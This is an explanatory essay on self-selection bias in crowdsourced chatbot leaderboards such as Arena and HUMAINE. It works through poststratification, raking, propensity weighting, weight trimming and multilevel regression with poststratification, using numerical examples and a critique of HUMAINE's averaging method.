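*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) provides good evidence that voters can become stricter even when the models stay the same. It examined 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that did not change during that time. "Both are bad" votes made up 17 percent of the total, and their share for the same pair rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. Returning voters became harsher, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote than earlier newcomers had been. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share fell in the first months after May 2023, when there were few votes,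 but showed no trend in 2024. On a leaderboard that counts "both bad" as half a win for each side, as Scale AI's Showdown does, such a change in strictness would shrink the gaps between models without changing their order.

A difference in taste between the volunteers and the public biases a comparison if it concerns something on which the models differ. Suppose that model A writes in bulleted lists and model B in paragraphs. Half of the public likes lists and chooses A 70 percent of the time, and the other half chooses it 30 percent of the time, so the models are tied. If 70 percent of the volunteers like lists, A wins 58 percent of their votes (0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30). Suppose that model C also writes in lists, and that both groups prefer A to C 60 percent of the time. A then wins 60 percent of the volunteers' votes, the same share as among the public, even though too many of the volunteers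 like lists.

A taste for lists or long answers causes selection bias only if volunteers have more or less of it than the target population. If the public likes long answers as much as the volunteers do, the votes should reflect the public's taste. Longer answers can also be better. *WorldPM* (2025) found that longer replies on the question-and-answer site StackExchange tended to get more upvotes, and suggests that people had put more effort into writing them.

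The potential for this bias depends on the task. On Showdown, much longer responses usually won. In *SocialArena* (2026), where raters judged short role-played replies on detailed criteria and had to justify each choice, the longer reply won only 51 percent of comparisons. For ordinary chatbot answers, style is probably the bigger concern, since Caoui found that Arena's users differed much more in their taste for bold text than in how much they valued coding ability.

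Developers can also make the problem worse by fitting a model to the people who vote. *The Trust Paradox* (2026) reports that Meta entered a chat-tuned variant of Llama 4 on Arena that differed substantially from the version it released. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that adding Arena data to a model's training raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark built from Arena prompts. This is only indirect evidence of fitting to voters, because an AI model judges ArenaHard and the training may simply have improved the answers to such prompts. The paper also found that some developers get much more Arena data than others, so any advantage from matching the volunteers' tastes would favor some models over others and would not cancel out when models are compared.

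Comparing volunteers' votes with experts' judgments reveals little about self-selection bias. For *VisionArena* (2024), a dataset of conversations about images, four PhD students judged a sample of the comparisons. The model ranking from their judgments had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the ranking from the volunteers' votes, which suggests the volunteers vote with some care. But PhD students may well share the tastes of people who try out AI models for fun, so the agreement doesn't show what the general public would prefer.

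Unlike vaccination, preferences have no official count to check against. The population is also less clear because a person's preference, unlike their vaccination status, may depend on the prompt, so N should count combinations of people and prompts. We can therefore learn very little about a preference dataset from a ρ estimated for a vaccination survey or an election poll.

### A few raters with many votes

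The derivation so far assumes that each person has one vote. It still works when people can vote as often as they like, if R stands for the number of votes a person casts. The result is then biased if people who vote more often prefer different models. Uneven vote counts also make the result less precise, as unequal weights do.

Suppose that 990 people vote once each and are evenly split between A and B. Another 10 people cast 28 votes each, and 80 percent of those votes go to A. These 10 people are 1 percent of the raters but supply 22 percent of the votes, and they raise A's share from 50 to 56.6 percent. If each person counted equally, A would have 50.3 percent.

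Arena's votes were similarly concentrated. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports that the site had collected around 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 users by January 2024, fewer than three per user on average. But in Chen and colleagues' data, the most active 1 percent of voter identifiers cast 22 percent of the votes. The identifiers come from network addresses, so a whole office may share one, and one person may have several.

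Frequent voters were also harsher. In the same month, people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.6 percentage points more likely to say that both answers were bad. Harshness mostly cancels out in a ranking, as described above, but a shared taste for one style would not. Even a few votes may matter, since *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing a few can change which model ranks first, both on Arena and on similar sites for images, web design and search.

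## How do poststratification and raking work on preference votes?

Suppose 1,000 people each vote once for either response A or response B. Of these raters, 800 are under 45 and 200 are 45 or older, but the target population is split evenly between the two age groups. A gets 60 percent of the younger raters' votes and 40 percent of the older raters' votes, or 56 percent overall.

Poststratification corrects the age imbalance by giving each rater the weight

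weight = the group's share of the population / the group's share of the raters.

Each younger rater gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each older rater gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, which is the group's share of the population divided by its share of the raters. The 800 younger raters then count as 500 people, and so do the 200 older ones. A's share of the vote falls to 50 percent (0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 40). This estimate is right only if the older raters vote as other older people would, which they may not if they differ in a trait that nobody recorded.

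Only the relative size of the weights matters. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to people who label tweets as offensive or harmless. In its simulation, people who are slow to take offense supply six of the nine labels on each tweet but make up only half of the population. Their weight is 0.75, and everyone else's is 1.5. Multiplying both by 4/3 gives 1 and 2, so including each label from the under-represented group twice has the same effect as weighting.

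A rater's weight depends on their group, not on their votes. Haziza and Beaumont (2017) explain in *Construction of Weights in Surveys* that one set of weights can therefore serve every question in a survey. Likewise, one set can serve every pair of models on a leaderboard.

### What weighting costs

Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because the result now depends heavily on a few people. In the example, half of it comes from 200 raters. The statistician Leslie Kish gave a simple formula for the loss, which Little and Vartivarian, in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?*, quote: the variance rises by the square of the weights' coefficient of variation (their standard deviation divided by their mean). In terms of the effective sample size, this is

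effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

Here the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares add up to 1,562.5, so the effective sample size is 1,000² / 1,562.5 = 640. The 95 percent interval widens from about ±3.1 points to about ±3.9.

This figure of 640 accounts only for variance. Little and Vartivarian point out that Kish's formula doesn't measure the reduction in bias, which is the reason for weighting. They also say the formula works best when the groups hardly differ in their answers. The groups do differ here, and an exact calculation gives 667.

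Researchers can also balance the raters by dropping some, as Kirk and colleagues did for PRISM's national samples. Here that would discard 600 younger raters and leave 400 people in total, so weighting makes better use of the votes.

Weighting is worth the loss of precision only if the groups disagree enough. If the two age groups had differed by less than about 4 points instead of 20, the unweighted share would typically have been closer to the truth than the weighted one. With 100,000 raters, the threshold falls to about 0.4 points, so weighting a large dataset on age adds little error even if age turns out to barely matter.

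Haziza and Beaumont ran a simulation in which people had very unequal chances of entering a random sample of 50. Ignoring the weights gave a more accurate estimate when the correlation between that chance and the answer was below 0.4, and using them was more accurate when it was 0.5 or higher. Volunteer data are harder to weight because nobody knows each person's chance of taking part, but the simulation is still a good reason not to weight a small dataset on whatever variables happen to be available.

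### Raking when only the totals are known

Poststratifying on several characteristics at once requires the population share of every combination of them. In *Post-stratification or non-response adjustment?*, Kolenikov (2016) complains that people often claim to have poststratified on race, age, gender, education and income when they can't have, because they would need a five-way table of population counts. He also advises having at least 50 respondents in each group. Five age groups, two genders, four levels of education and five levels of AI use make 200 combinations, which would require 10,000 raters even if they were spread evenly, as volunteers never are.

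Raking needs only the total for each characteristic separately. *An Iterative Procedure for Estimation in Contingency Tables* (Fienberg) credits the procedure to W. Edwards Deming and Frederick Stephan, who proposed it in 1940, and proves that it converges. *Practical Considerations in Raking Survey Data* (Battaglia, Hoaglin and Frankel, 2009) explains that the name suggests smoothing soil by raking it back and forth in two perpendicular directions.

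For example, a sample of 100 raters might include 70 who are young and 70 who have a degree, while in the population 50 percent are young and 40 percent have a degree. Raking first matches age by multiplying young raters' weights by 50/70 and older raters' weights by 50/30. Graduates now hold 69 percent of the total weight, so the second step multiplies their weights by 40/69 and everyone else's by 60/31. This puts age slightly off again, so raking goes back to the first step.

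| | Young, degree | Young, no degree | Older, degree | Older, no degree | All young | All with degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 50 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 70 | 70 |
| After matching age | 35.7 | 14.3 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 50 | 69.0 |
| After matching degrees | 20.7 | 27.7 | 19.3 | 32.3 | 48.4 | 40 |
| After matching age again | 21.4 | 28.6 | 18.7 | 31.3 | 50 | 40.1 |
| After matching degrees again | 21.3 | 28.7 | 18.7 | 31.3 | 50.0 | 40 |
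| Final weight of each rater | 0.43 | 1.43 | 0.93 | 3.13 | | |

After four steps the weights barely change. The ten older raters without a degree now account for 31 percent of the total weight. By Kish's formula, the effective sample size is about 60 out of 100.

Raking doesn't correct the relation between age and education. Among the raters, the odds of having a degree are 50 to 20 for young people and 20 to 10 for older people, a ratio of 1.25 between the two. Each raking step multiplies the weights of everyone in an age group, or everyone at a level of education, by the same number. These multipliers cancel out of the odds ratio, so it stays at 1.25 after any number of steps. That ratio would be right if a person's chance of taking part were a factor for age times a factor for education. It would be wrong if, say, the site appealed to young graduates more than their age and education separately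 would explain.

Suppose the population has 25 young graduates per 100 people and 15 older ones. The totals are the same as above, but the odds ratio is 2.3, and raking puts young graduates at 21.3 instead of 25. If having a degree shifts people's preferences by the same number of points in both age groups, the errors in the four groups cancel out. If A wins 70 percent of votes from young graduates and 50 percent from everyone else, the errors don't fully cancel. The true share is then 55 percent, the unweighted estimate is 60 and the raked estimate is 54.3, so raking removes most of the error even though the unweighted sample was badly unbalanced.

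Kolenikov's example, a simulated survey of university alumni, has an even smaller gap. Raking on graduation year and degree gave an estimate of 9,954 bachelor's graduates from 2007 when there were 10,000, and the estimates for the other three groups were also off by 46 people each. He cautions that he did not build strong interactions into the simulation, meaning that the effect of a degree on the chance of responding depended little on the graduation year.

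If population counts are available for a combination of characteristics, one can rake on that combination as a single characteristic. Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018) did this for every pair of demographic variables in *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, a study for the Pew Research Center. The totals can also come from different sources, such as a census for age and a survey for political party.

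Prompt topics can be used as another total if the weights apply to votes instead of people. Raking would then match both the age mix and the topic mix to their targets. But it would keep the raters' own pattern of which age groups ask about which topics, which may differ from the public's.

Battaglia and colleagues recommend raking on characteristics that are related both to the answers and to who takes part. Raking usually converges after 3 to 10 rounds. It can be slow when a category contains less than 1 percent of the sample, and it may never converge if the totals contradict each other. Each round matches the last characteristic exactly and the others only nearly, so they suggest putting the most important one last.

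Many sets of weights would satisfy the same totals. Haziza and Beaumont show that raking produces the set closest to the starting weights, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of distance. This makes raking a cautious choice, but the resulting weights can still be wrong.

### Propensity weighting

In a probability sample, the researcher weights each person by one divided by their chance of selection. Propensity weighting tries to do the same for volunteers by estimating how over-represented each kind of person is. It requires a reference sample, a dataset of individuals who represent the population, with the same characteristics recorded as for the volunteers. The people in the reference sample don't need to have voted on any AI responses.

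Mercer and colleagues combined online survey respondents with a reference dataset built mainly from a large census survey. They then fitted a model that guesses, from a person's characteristics, which of the two datasets the person came from. The weight is

weight = probability of coming from the reference sample / probability of coming from the volunteers.

With a single characteristic, this gives the same answer as poststratification. If we add a reference sample of 500 younger and 500 older people to the 1,000 raters at the start of this section, the combined data contain 500 older people from the reference sample and 200 older volunteers. Each older volunteer therefore gets a weight of 500/200 = 2.5, and each younger volunteer gets 500/800 = 0.625.

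Propensity weighting is more useful with many characteristics, because a flexible model can detect that young male graduates who use AI daily are heavily over-represented without anyone having to define that group. The drawback is that it can give some volunteers very large weights. A rater with a 98 percent estimated probability of coming from the reference sample gets a weight of 49. Kolenikov describes a common remedy, sorting people into five groups by their estimated probability and using one average weight per group. In Mercer and colleagues' tests, propensity weighting on its own never did better than raking, so the extra flexibility seems to have helped little.

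### Empty groups and extreme weights

Weighting can't correct for a group with no votes, such as Asian women aged 45 to 54 in PRISM. The usual solution is to merge the group with a similar one. Battaglia and colleagues suggest considering this for any category that makes up less than about 2 percent of the sample or of the population. Merging assumes that the people in the combined group think alike, and someone has to decide whether these women resemble younger Asian women or other women of their age.

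Groups with one or two raters are almost as awkward. If a group makes up 5 percent of the population but only one of 1,000 raters belongs to it, that rater gets a weight of 50. If that rater changed their vote, the overall result would move by 5 points.

Trimming limits how much any one person can count. In the version Haziza and Beaumont describe, the statistician picks a maximum, lowers every larger weight to it, and scales up the remaining weights so the total stays the same. With a maximum of 2 in the first example, the older raters' weight falls from 2.5 to 2 and the younger raters' weight rises from 0.625 to 0.75. Older raters then carry 40 percent of the total weight instead of 50, and A's share is 52 percent.

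The table compares the options, assuming the true share is 50 percent. "Typical error" is the root mean squared error, which combines bias and variance.

| | Estimate for A | Effective sample size out of 1,000 (variance only) | Typical error, 100 raters | Typical error, 1,000 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 56% | 1,000 | 7.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Weights trimmed at 2 | 52% | 800 | 5.8 points | 2.6 points |
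| Full weights | 50% | 640 | 6.1 points | 1.9 points |

With 100 raters, trimming helps slightly because the drop in variance outweighs the 2 points of bias it brings back. With 1,000 raters, trimming increases the overall error, because the variance is already lower but the added bias is the same. Larger datasets therefore need less trimming.

In real data the true share is unknown, which makes the maximum weight hard to choose. Haziza and Beaumont warn that a poor choice can make the estimate worse than not trimming. After trimming, the weighted sample also no longer matches the population totals, and raking again may push some weights back over the maximum. Battaglia and colleagues therefore trim during raking, but if the limits are too tight, no set of weights will satisfy both the limits and the totals.

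### Weights that fit the whole but not a part

The Cooperative Election Study, a very large US survey, has weights that make it representative of American adults and of each state. In *The issue with analyzing small groups in large-N surveys*, Soler checked whether these weights also work for smaller groups. With these weights, the estimated Democratic share of the presidential vote among federal employees was 48 percent. Soler then raked the federal employees separately to official figures on their gender, education, race, age and region, and the share rose to 57 percent.

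There is no official count of how federal employees vote, so the 57 percent might be wrong too. The change was much smaller for the other four groups, around 1 to 3 points. Some of the mismatch may not come from selection. Men made up 53 percent of the people who said they had given blood but only 46 percent of actual donors, and Soler suspects that men exaggerate more. Weighting the claimed donors to match actual donors does not correct false claims.

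The same problem arises when a leaderboard publishes a separate ranking for coding. Suppose 200 of the younger raters and 10 of the older ones ask about coding. With weights of 0.625 and 2.5, they count as 125 and 25 people, so older raters hold 17 percent of the weight in the coding ranking. If 30 percent of the people who ask chatbots about coding are over 45, the coding ranking still underrepresents them, even though the overall ranking has exactly the right age mix.

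Separate weights for each category would fix this, provided that the makeup of the population asking about coding is known. Haziza and Beaumont note that such weights often give more accurate estimates for the subgroup, but they prefer a single set for most surveys, partly because the subgroup figures then add up to the overall figure. This consistency is important for official statistics but matters less for a leaderboard, because nobody adds up its categories.

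### Putting the weights into a ranking

Fitting the ordinary Bradley–Terry model means choosing the scores that maximize the sum, over all votes, of the logarithm of the probability that the winner would win. The weighted version multiplies each term by the weight of the vote:

maximize the sum over votes of w × log [ 1 / (1 + e^(s_loser − s_winner)) ],

where w is the weight of the vote and s stands for a model's score. A vote with a weight of 2.5 has the same effect as two and a half identical votes. With only two models, the best-fitting scores reproduce the weighted share of votes exactly. In the example with 1,000 raters, A's unweighted 56 percent is worth a lead of 42 points on the chess scale, and the weights reduce it to zero.

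Weighted versions of the model are already in use, though for other purposes. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses one, with a weight for each comparison, to score a software agent's attempts at a programming task. Arena weights its votes so that a tie counts as both a win and a loss, as *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* describes. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) divides each Arena vote by the share of votes that its pair of models received, because some pairs come up more often than others. None of these weights depends on who voted, but the formula would be the same if they did. (Weights can go into the training of a reward model in much the same way, with less predictable results.)

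Many raters vote more than once, so the weight of a vote also has to account for the number of votes. If people are supposed to count equally, then

weight of a vote = the rater's weight / the number of votes that the rater cast.

If an older rater with a weight of 2.5 votes 50 times, each vote counts for 0.05, while a single vote from a rater with the same weight who votes only once counts for the full 2.5. The population and sample shares used to compute the weight must also be shares of people rather than votes. Otherwise, a few older raters who vote often could make it look as if the site had plenty of older raters.

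Fifty votes reveal much more about a person's taste than one vote does, but the division treats a person with fifty votes and a person with one as equally informative. If frequent voters have the same tastes as everyone else, it loses precision without reducing bias. Counting at most, say, 20 votes per person would be a reasonable compromise. Even if the target is conversations instead of people, the number of votes is a poor measure of how much someone uses chatbots, since a person can use one all day and never vote.

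Poststratification and raking both require knowing which votes came from the same person. The Arena data in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* do not identify voters, unlike the older data that Chen and colleagues used.

### Intervals that count people

Calculating confidence intervals requires the same information, because votes from the same person are not independent. Suppose 100 raters cast ten votes each, and the votes split evenly between two models. A formula that treats these as 1,000 independent votes gives a margin of error of about 3.1 percentage points. If the correlation between any two votes by the same rater is 0.2, the margin should be about 5.2 points.

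A simple way to calculate an accurate interval for each model's score is to resample raters, a form of the bootstrap. The analyst draws 100 raters at random from the 100 in the data, putting each one back after the draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each rater drawn keeps all of their votes. The analyst then recalculates the weights, fits the Bradley–Terry model and records the scores. After about a thousand repetitions, the middle 95 percent of each model's recorded scores gives its interval. Resampling individual votes would treat votes from the same person as independent and make the interval too narrow.

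The weights need to be recalculated in each bootstrap repetition because they depend on who happened to take part. Recalculating them also exposes groups that are too small. A group with three raters will be missing from about 5 percent of the repetitions, leaving nobody for raking to weight up. The resulting interval still accounts only for chance, not selection bias.

Merging small groups makes it impossible to learn about each one separately. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) instead estimates how each model's score varies with a rater's age, ethnicity and politics, then averages the results, weighting them by census shares.

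## How does multilevel regression and poststratification work on pairwise comparisons?

Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) first predicts the preferences of every type of person in the population, including types with few or no raters. It then averages the predictions by population share. The method comes from political polling. Gelman and Little (1997), in *Postratification into many categories using hierarchical logistic regression*, applied it to US pre-election polls because it could handle many more population groups than classical methods. Park, Gelman and Bafumi (2004), in *Bayesian Multilevel Estimation with Poststratification*, used it to estimate opinion in each state from national polls, and its estimates matched election results better than those from the models political scientists normally used.

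The averaging step is ordinary poststratification. Gelman (2007), in *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling*, writes it as

estimate = Σ (N_j × θ_j) / Σ N_j.

Each j is a cell, meaning one combination of characteristics, such as women aged 45 to 54 with a degree. N_j is the number of people in that cell in the population, and θ_j is the estimated share of them who prefer response A to response B. Poststratification takes θ_j only from the votes of raters in that cell. MRP takes it from a regression on everyone's votes:

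log-odds of preferring A = overall level + age effect + gender effect + education effect.

Log-odds work like a difference between Bradley–Terry scores: 0 means an even chance and 1 means 73 percent.

Adding up effects keeps the number of unknowns manageable. In an example from *Poststratification*, part of the documentation for the statistical programming language Stan, 4 age groups, 2 sexes, 5 income groups and 50 states combine into 2,000 cells but need only 61 effects.

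MRP also predicts preferences for empty cells, such as PRISM's missing Asian women aged 45 to 54. It uses data from other women, other Asian raters and other people aged 45 to 54, rather than merging the cell with one other group. If the overall level is 0 and the effects are +0.2 for women, −0.3 for Asian raters and +0.4 for people aged 45 to 54, the predicted log-odds are 0.3, or a 57 percent chance of preferring A. This is still a guess, because it assumes that the effect of being Asian is the same for men and women and at every age. Analysts can relax this assumption by adding effects for particular combinations, called interactions.

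### How partial pooling steadies small groups

*Introduction to MRP*, an online tutorial, gives the example of a survey with ten Hispanic respondents, none of whom agree with a statement. An ordinary regression would estimate that no Hispanic person agrees. A multilevel regression moves the estimate for a small group towards the average of all groups, and moves it further when the group has fewer respondents. Statisticians call this partial pooling.

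For a simple model that works on percentages, Gelman gives the formula

group estimate = (n/σ_y² × the group's own share + 1/σ_θ² × the average) / (n/σ_y² + 1/σ_θ²),

where n is the number of raters in the group, σ_y is the spread of individual votes and σ_θ is the spread of true shares between groups. When votes split about evenly, σ_y is 0.5. If groups typically differ from the average by 10 percentage points, σ_θ is 0.1, and the formula simplifies to

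group estimate = (n × the group's own share + 25 × the average) / (n + 25).

The average therefore counts as much as 25 extra raters. The table applies this to a group that makes up 5 percent of the population, in a dataset of 1,000 raters where the average is 50 percent. The last two columns show how far the result for the whole population moves if one rater in the group switches sides.

| Raters in the group | Votes for A | Group's own share | Partially pooled share | One changed vote, raking | One changed vote, pooling |
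|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | unknown | 50% | no estimate | no effect |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 51.9% | 5 points | 0.19 points |
| 4 | 3 | 75% | 53.4% | 1.25 points | 0.17 points |
| 25 | 17 | 68% | 59.0% | 0.20 points | 0.10 points |
| 400 | 280 | 70% | 68.8% | 0.01 points | 0.01 points |

Gelman shows that partial pooling is roughly equivalent to shrinking each weight towards 1 by the same proportion as it shrinks the group's estimate, which here reduces a lone rater's weight from 50 to 2.9. This is somewhat like trimming, but nobody has to pick a maximum weight because the regression estimates σ_θ from how much the groups differ. Where they hardly differ, it shrinks the weights almost to 1. The implied weights therefore change from one question to the next, whereas raking uses the same weights for every question.

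Two age groups give almost no information about how much age groups differ in general. Stan's documentation warns that with so few groups, the analyst has to make a strong assumption about that spread.

### When pooling pulls the wrong way

Partial pooling works well when small groups deviate from the average in different directions. In volunteer data, small groups may deviate in the same direction, because the groups that rarely take part could have something in common, such as little interest in AI.

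Suppose the population has 20 groups of equal size. Ten of them supply 96 raters each and split evenly between A and B. The other ten supply 4 raters each, and 70 percent of their members prefer A. The true share for A is 60 percent. Counting all raters equally gives about 51 percent on average. Poststratification alone gives 60 percent on average, with a typical error of just under 4 points. The pooling formula with the same σ_θ of 0.1, which is the correct spread here, gives about 53 percent, because it pulls the estimate for every small group towards an average that the large groups dominate.

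The remedy is to pull the estimates for small groups towards those for similar groups. *Introduction to MRP* does this for US states by including each state's past Republican vote in the regression, so that the estimate for Vermont, which has few respondents, relies more on states that vote like Vermont. For raters, the analyst could include how often each person uses AI. If the ten small groups all use AI infrequently, the estimate for each would then draw on data from the others.

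MRP also requires ignorable selection. Gelman describes the implicit model as simple random sampling within each cell. If the few older volunteers on a leaderboard are retired programmers, MRP will treat their preferences as typical of all older people, and partial pooling will reduce this error but not remove it.

*Introduction to MRP* includes a test in which this condition held by design. The tutorial drew 5,000 people from a survey of nearly 60,000, favoring older people, men, white people and residents of Republican states, and included all of these characteristics in its regression. MRP brought the estimates much closer to the full survey's, but some bias remained. Part of the remaining error may be due to chance and part to pooling.

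Nor is a regression always more believable than weights. Gelman compared two surveys of New York City from 1999 and 2001. Weighted averages showed the share of adults in good health rising by 3.4 points, while a regression that controlled for the same characteristics put the rise at 6.6 points. He trusted the weights more in that case, because his team had built them specifically to estimate citywide averages. (The regression was an ordinary one, without partial pooling.)

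### HUMAINE's design

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* describes HUMAINE, the fullest application of this method to AI preferences. Researchers at Prolific recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain through the company's own platform, paid them £9 an hour, and asked them to compare 28 language models. The ranking covers models from 2025, and Prolific has since added newer ones, so this section focuses on the method.

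Each rater picked a topic and chatted with two anonymous models at once, sending every message to both. Raters had to send at least three messages before judging, and the median conversation had six turns. They then chose a winner or declared a tie on five questions: reasoning and task performance, communication style, how smoothly the conversation went, trust and safety, and the overall winner. Another AI model flagged lazy or repetitive messages and warned the raters who sent them. The researchers removed raters with three warnings, who made up less than 1.6 percent of the sample.

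Recruitment followed 22 strata:

| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 18–34, 35–54, 55 and over | 18–34, 35–54, 55 and over |
| Ethnicity | White, African American, Hispanic, Asian | White, Black, Asian, Other |
| Politics | Democrat, Republican, Independent | Conservative, Labour, Liberal Democrat, Green, Reform UK |

Each stratum had between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons. The strata overlap, so a young Hispanic Democrat belongs to three of them. Within each stratum, an algorithm chose which models to pair, favoring pairs whose outcome was hard to predict.

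HUMAINE estimates demographic effects for each model instead of each pair of models. Each model has a baseline score θ and an adjustment u for each demographic group, so a comparison between any two models helps to estimate the scores of both. A separate MRP for each pair would have too little data, because 28 models make 378 pairs. The dataset's 119,890 judgments amount to about 24,000 comparisons with five answers each, or about 63 comparisons per pair, which is far too few to estimate the effects of age, ethnicity and politics.

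For a particular rater, the lead of model A over model B is

η = (θ_A − θ_B) + (d_A − d_B), where d = (u_age + u_ethnicity + u_politics) / √3.

The division by √3 keeps the three adjustments together on the same scale as one. A Bradley–Terry–Davidson model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to allow ties, then turns the lead into probabilities:

P(A wins) = e^η / Z, P(tie) = ν / Z, P(B wins) = e^(−η) / Z, with Z = e^η + e^(−η) + ν.

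ν sets how common ties are on a given question. If ν is 0.22, two equally good models tie 10 percent of the time, which is about how often HUMAINE's raters declared a tie on the overall winner. At the same ν, if A leads by η = 0.5, A wins 66.6 percent of comparisons, ties 8.9 percent and loses 24.5 percent. Excluding ties, A wins 73 percent, the same as for a lead of 1 in the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula, because the log-odds here are 2η.

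The regression applies partial pooling to the adjustments. It multiplies standard normal values by a number τ, with a separate τ for age, ethnicity and politics on each question, then centers the results so that the adjustments for each characteristic average zero. Prolific's *HUMAINE*, an account of an earlier release with 27 models, calls τ a "volume control". If age groups differ consistently, τ for age grows, and so do the age adjustments. The starting assumption is that τ is small, about 0.08 on average, but the data can override it. Age has few groups, but its τ applies to the age adjustments of all 28 models, so the regression has far more data to estimate it than a poll with a single question would provide.

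Finally, the researchers average each model's adjustments, weighting them by population share, and add the result to θ. They use these adjusted scores to calculate each model's expected points in a round-robin tournament, counting a tie as half a point.

### How far do the rankings shift?

To measure disagreement, the researchers took the absolute difference between a model's rank in a demographic group and its overall rank, then averaged these differences. The mean shift was 2.8 places for age, 1.5 for politics and 1.3 for ethnicity. Mistral's Magistral Medium, for example, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it fell from second to tenth.

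Some of each shift is noise, because many of the lower-ranked models have nearly identical scores and can easily change places. But the strata contain similar numbers of comparisons, so noise should affect all three shifts similarly, and it doesn't easily explain why the shift for age is about twice as large as the other two.

Age may not be the cause, though, because the raters chose their own topics, as in PRISM and Arena, and the regression has no term for topic. A difference in what people ask about can therefore look like a difference in taste. Prolific says it plans to study how topics and demographics interact.

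A model's rank can also shift a lot even when preferences barely differ between groups. Suppose a model's age adjustments are −0.1 for the youngest group, 0 for the middle one and +0.1 for the oldest. Against an equally good model with no age adjustments, it wins 47 percent of decided votes from the youngest raters and 53 percent from the oldest. This 6-point gap is enough to reorder closely matched models, but most people in both groups would hardly notice which of the two they were using.

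### Averaging scores instead of votes

HUMAINE differs from ordinary MRP in the final averaging. Because its adjustments are added together, the population average depends only on how many people are in each single group. Like raking, the method therefore needs only one-way totals, such as the share of people over 55 and the share who are Republicans, and not the share who are Republicans over 55.

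Ordinary MRP needs the whole joint table because it converts each cell's log-odds into a probability before averaging, so the result depends on how groups overlap. Suppose the overall log-odds for A are 1, and two characteristics each add 1.5 for half the population and subtract 1.5 for the other half. If both characteristics add 1.5 for the same people, half the population has log-odds of 4 and half has −2, and A wins 55 percent of votes. If one characteristic adds 1.5 and the other subtracts 1.5 for everyone, all log-odds are 1 and A wins 73 percent. The one-way totals and the average log-odds are the same in both cases.

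One-way totals are convenient, but they yield an average score, which does not correspond to an average vote. If 30 percent of people have log-odds of +3 for A over B, they choose A 95 percent of the time. If the other 70 percent have log-odds of −1, they choose A 27 percent of the time. The average log-odds are 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.2, which converts to a 55 percent win rate for A. But A would receive only 47 percent of the population's votes (0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 27), so B would win the vote even though A has the higher average score.

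HUMAINE presents its results as expected wins and ties, so it should average probabilities rather than scores. Because it averages scores, its published points are those expected if every judge had the average person's taste. Averaging scores could be defended if the aim were to give strong preferences more weight.

The error is probably small, because partial pooling keeps the groups' estimates close together. With τ at its assumed average of 0.08, the log-odds of different types of people would typically differ from the average by about 0.2, and the two ways of averaging would disagree by less than a third of a percentage point. If τ were three times as large, the disagreement could reach about 2 points, enough to swap the ranks of models that are nearly tied. The researchers report rank shifts but not the fitted values of τ, so the exact size of the error is unknown.

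Fixing the problem would not take much computing. The three characteristics make 36 cells in the United States and 60 in Britain. The researchers could predict the outcome in each cell and average the predictions, weighting each by the cell's population. Finding population counts for all 96 cells would be harder.

The assumption that effects add up is a separate weakness. The researchers tested this assumption only on how often raters declared a tie, not on which model they preferred. Interactions accounted for between 7 and 50 percent of the variation in tie rates, depending on the country and the pair of characteristics. The highest figure, for politics and ethnicity in Britain, relies partly on tiny cells, such as the one for Black supporters of Reform UK, which has 26 observations. In the United States, no interaction exceeded 2 percentage points.

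The researchers left out interactions to keep the model simple and avoid fitting noise in small cells. They suggest that partial pooling captures some of the interactions anyway, but this seems wrong, because a regression with no interaction terms always predicts additive effects, however strongly it pools. They also concede that their cells for pairs of characteristics are large enough to model. Partial pooling was invented for small cells, so it would have been more natural to include those pairwise interactions and shrink them as the data warranted.

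### What did the census weights change?

The researchers don't publish a ranking without the population weights, so their results don't show how much weighting mattered. In its account of the earlier release, Prolific says the differences between demographic groups were too small to "fundamentally alter the top-level rankings", which suggests that weighting had little effect on the top ranks.

The recruitment makes this likely, because HUMAINE collected similar numbers of comparisons from each age group and US adults also divide fairly evenly by age. *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* gives census figures of 29 percent aged 18 to 34, 33 percent aged 35 to 54 and 38 percent aged 55 or over. The model in the earlier example wins 47 percent of decided votes from the youngest raters and 53 percent from the oldest. It would win 50 percent overall with three equal age groups, 50.3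 percent with census shares and 48.5 percent with the much younger age mix of Scale AI's Showdown. Balanced recruitment had therefore removed most of the age bias before any weighting.

Ethnicity needs a much larger correction, because white people are a majority of Americans but make up only one of four similarly sized strata. But the rankings differed least by ethnicity, so this correction probably changed little too. The dataset is public, so anyone could fit the model and compare the rankings with and without weights.

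The source of the political shares is also unclear. The researchers describe all their population weights as census data, but the US census does not record party, as *Introduction to MRP* notes, and neither does the British census. They presumably used a survey or election results. These describe different populations, because many adults don't vote. The five British groups leave out supporters of the Scottish National Party and people who support no party. For a rater with no recorded politics, the model sets the political adjustment to zero.

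The regression also has no term for the individual rater. This would be a serious omission on Arena, where a few people cast many of the votes, but it matters little in HUMAINE. If the 23,404 participants are all different people, they made an average of 1.02 comparisons each, and no regression can separate a person's lasting taste from chance using one vote.

### Everyone had joined Prolific

In a summary of *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Prolific writes that the HUMAINE leaderboard "reflects the population rather than the sample". This is true only if people on Prolific judge chatbots as other people of the same age, ethnicity and politics do. All of HUMAINE's raters had signed up to Prolific and agreed to spend about 15 minutes talking to AI models. The regression doesn't include experience with AI, or gender or education, two omissions the researchers acknowledge.

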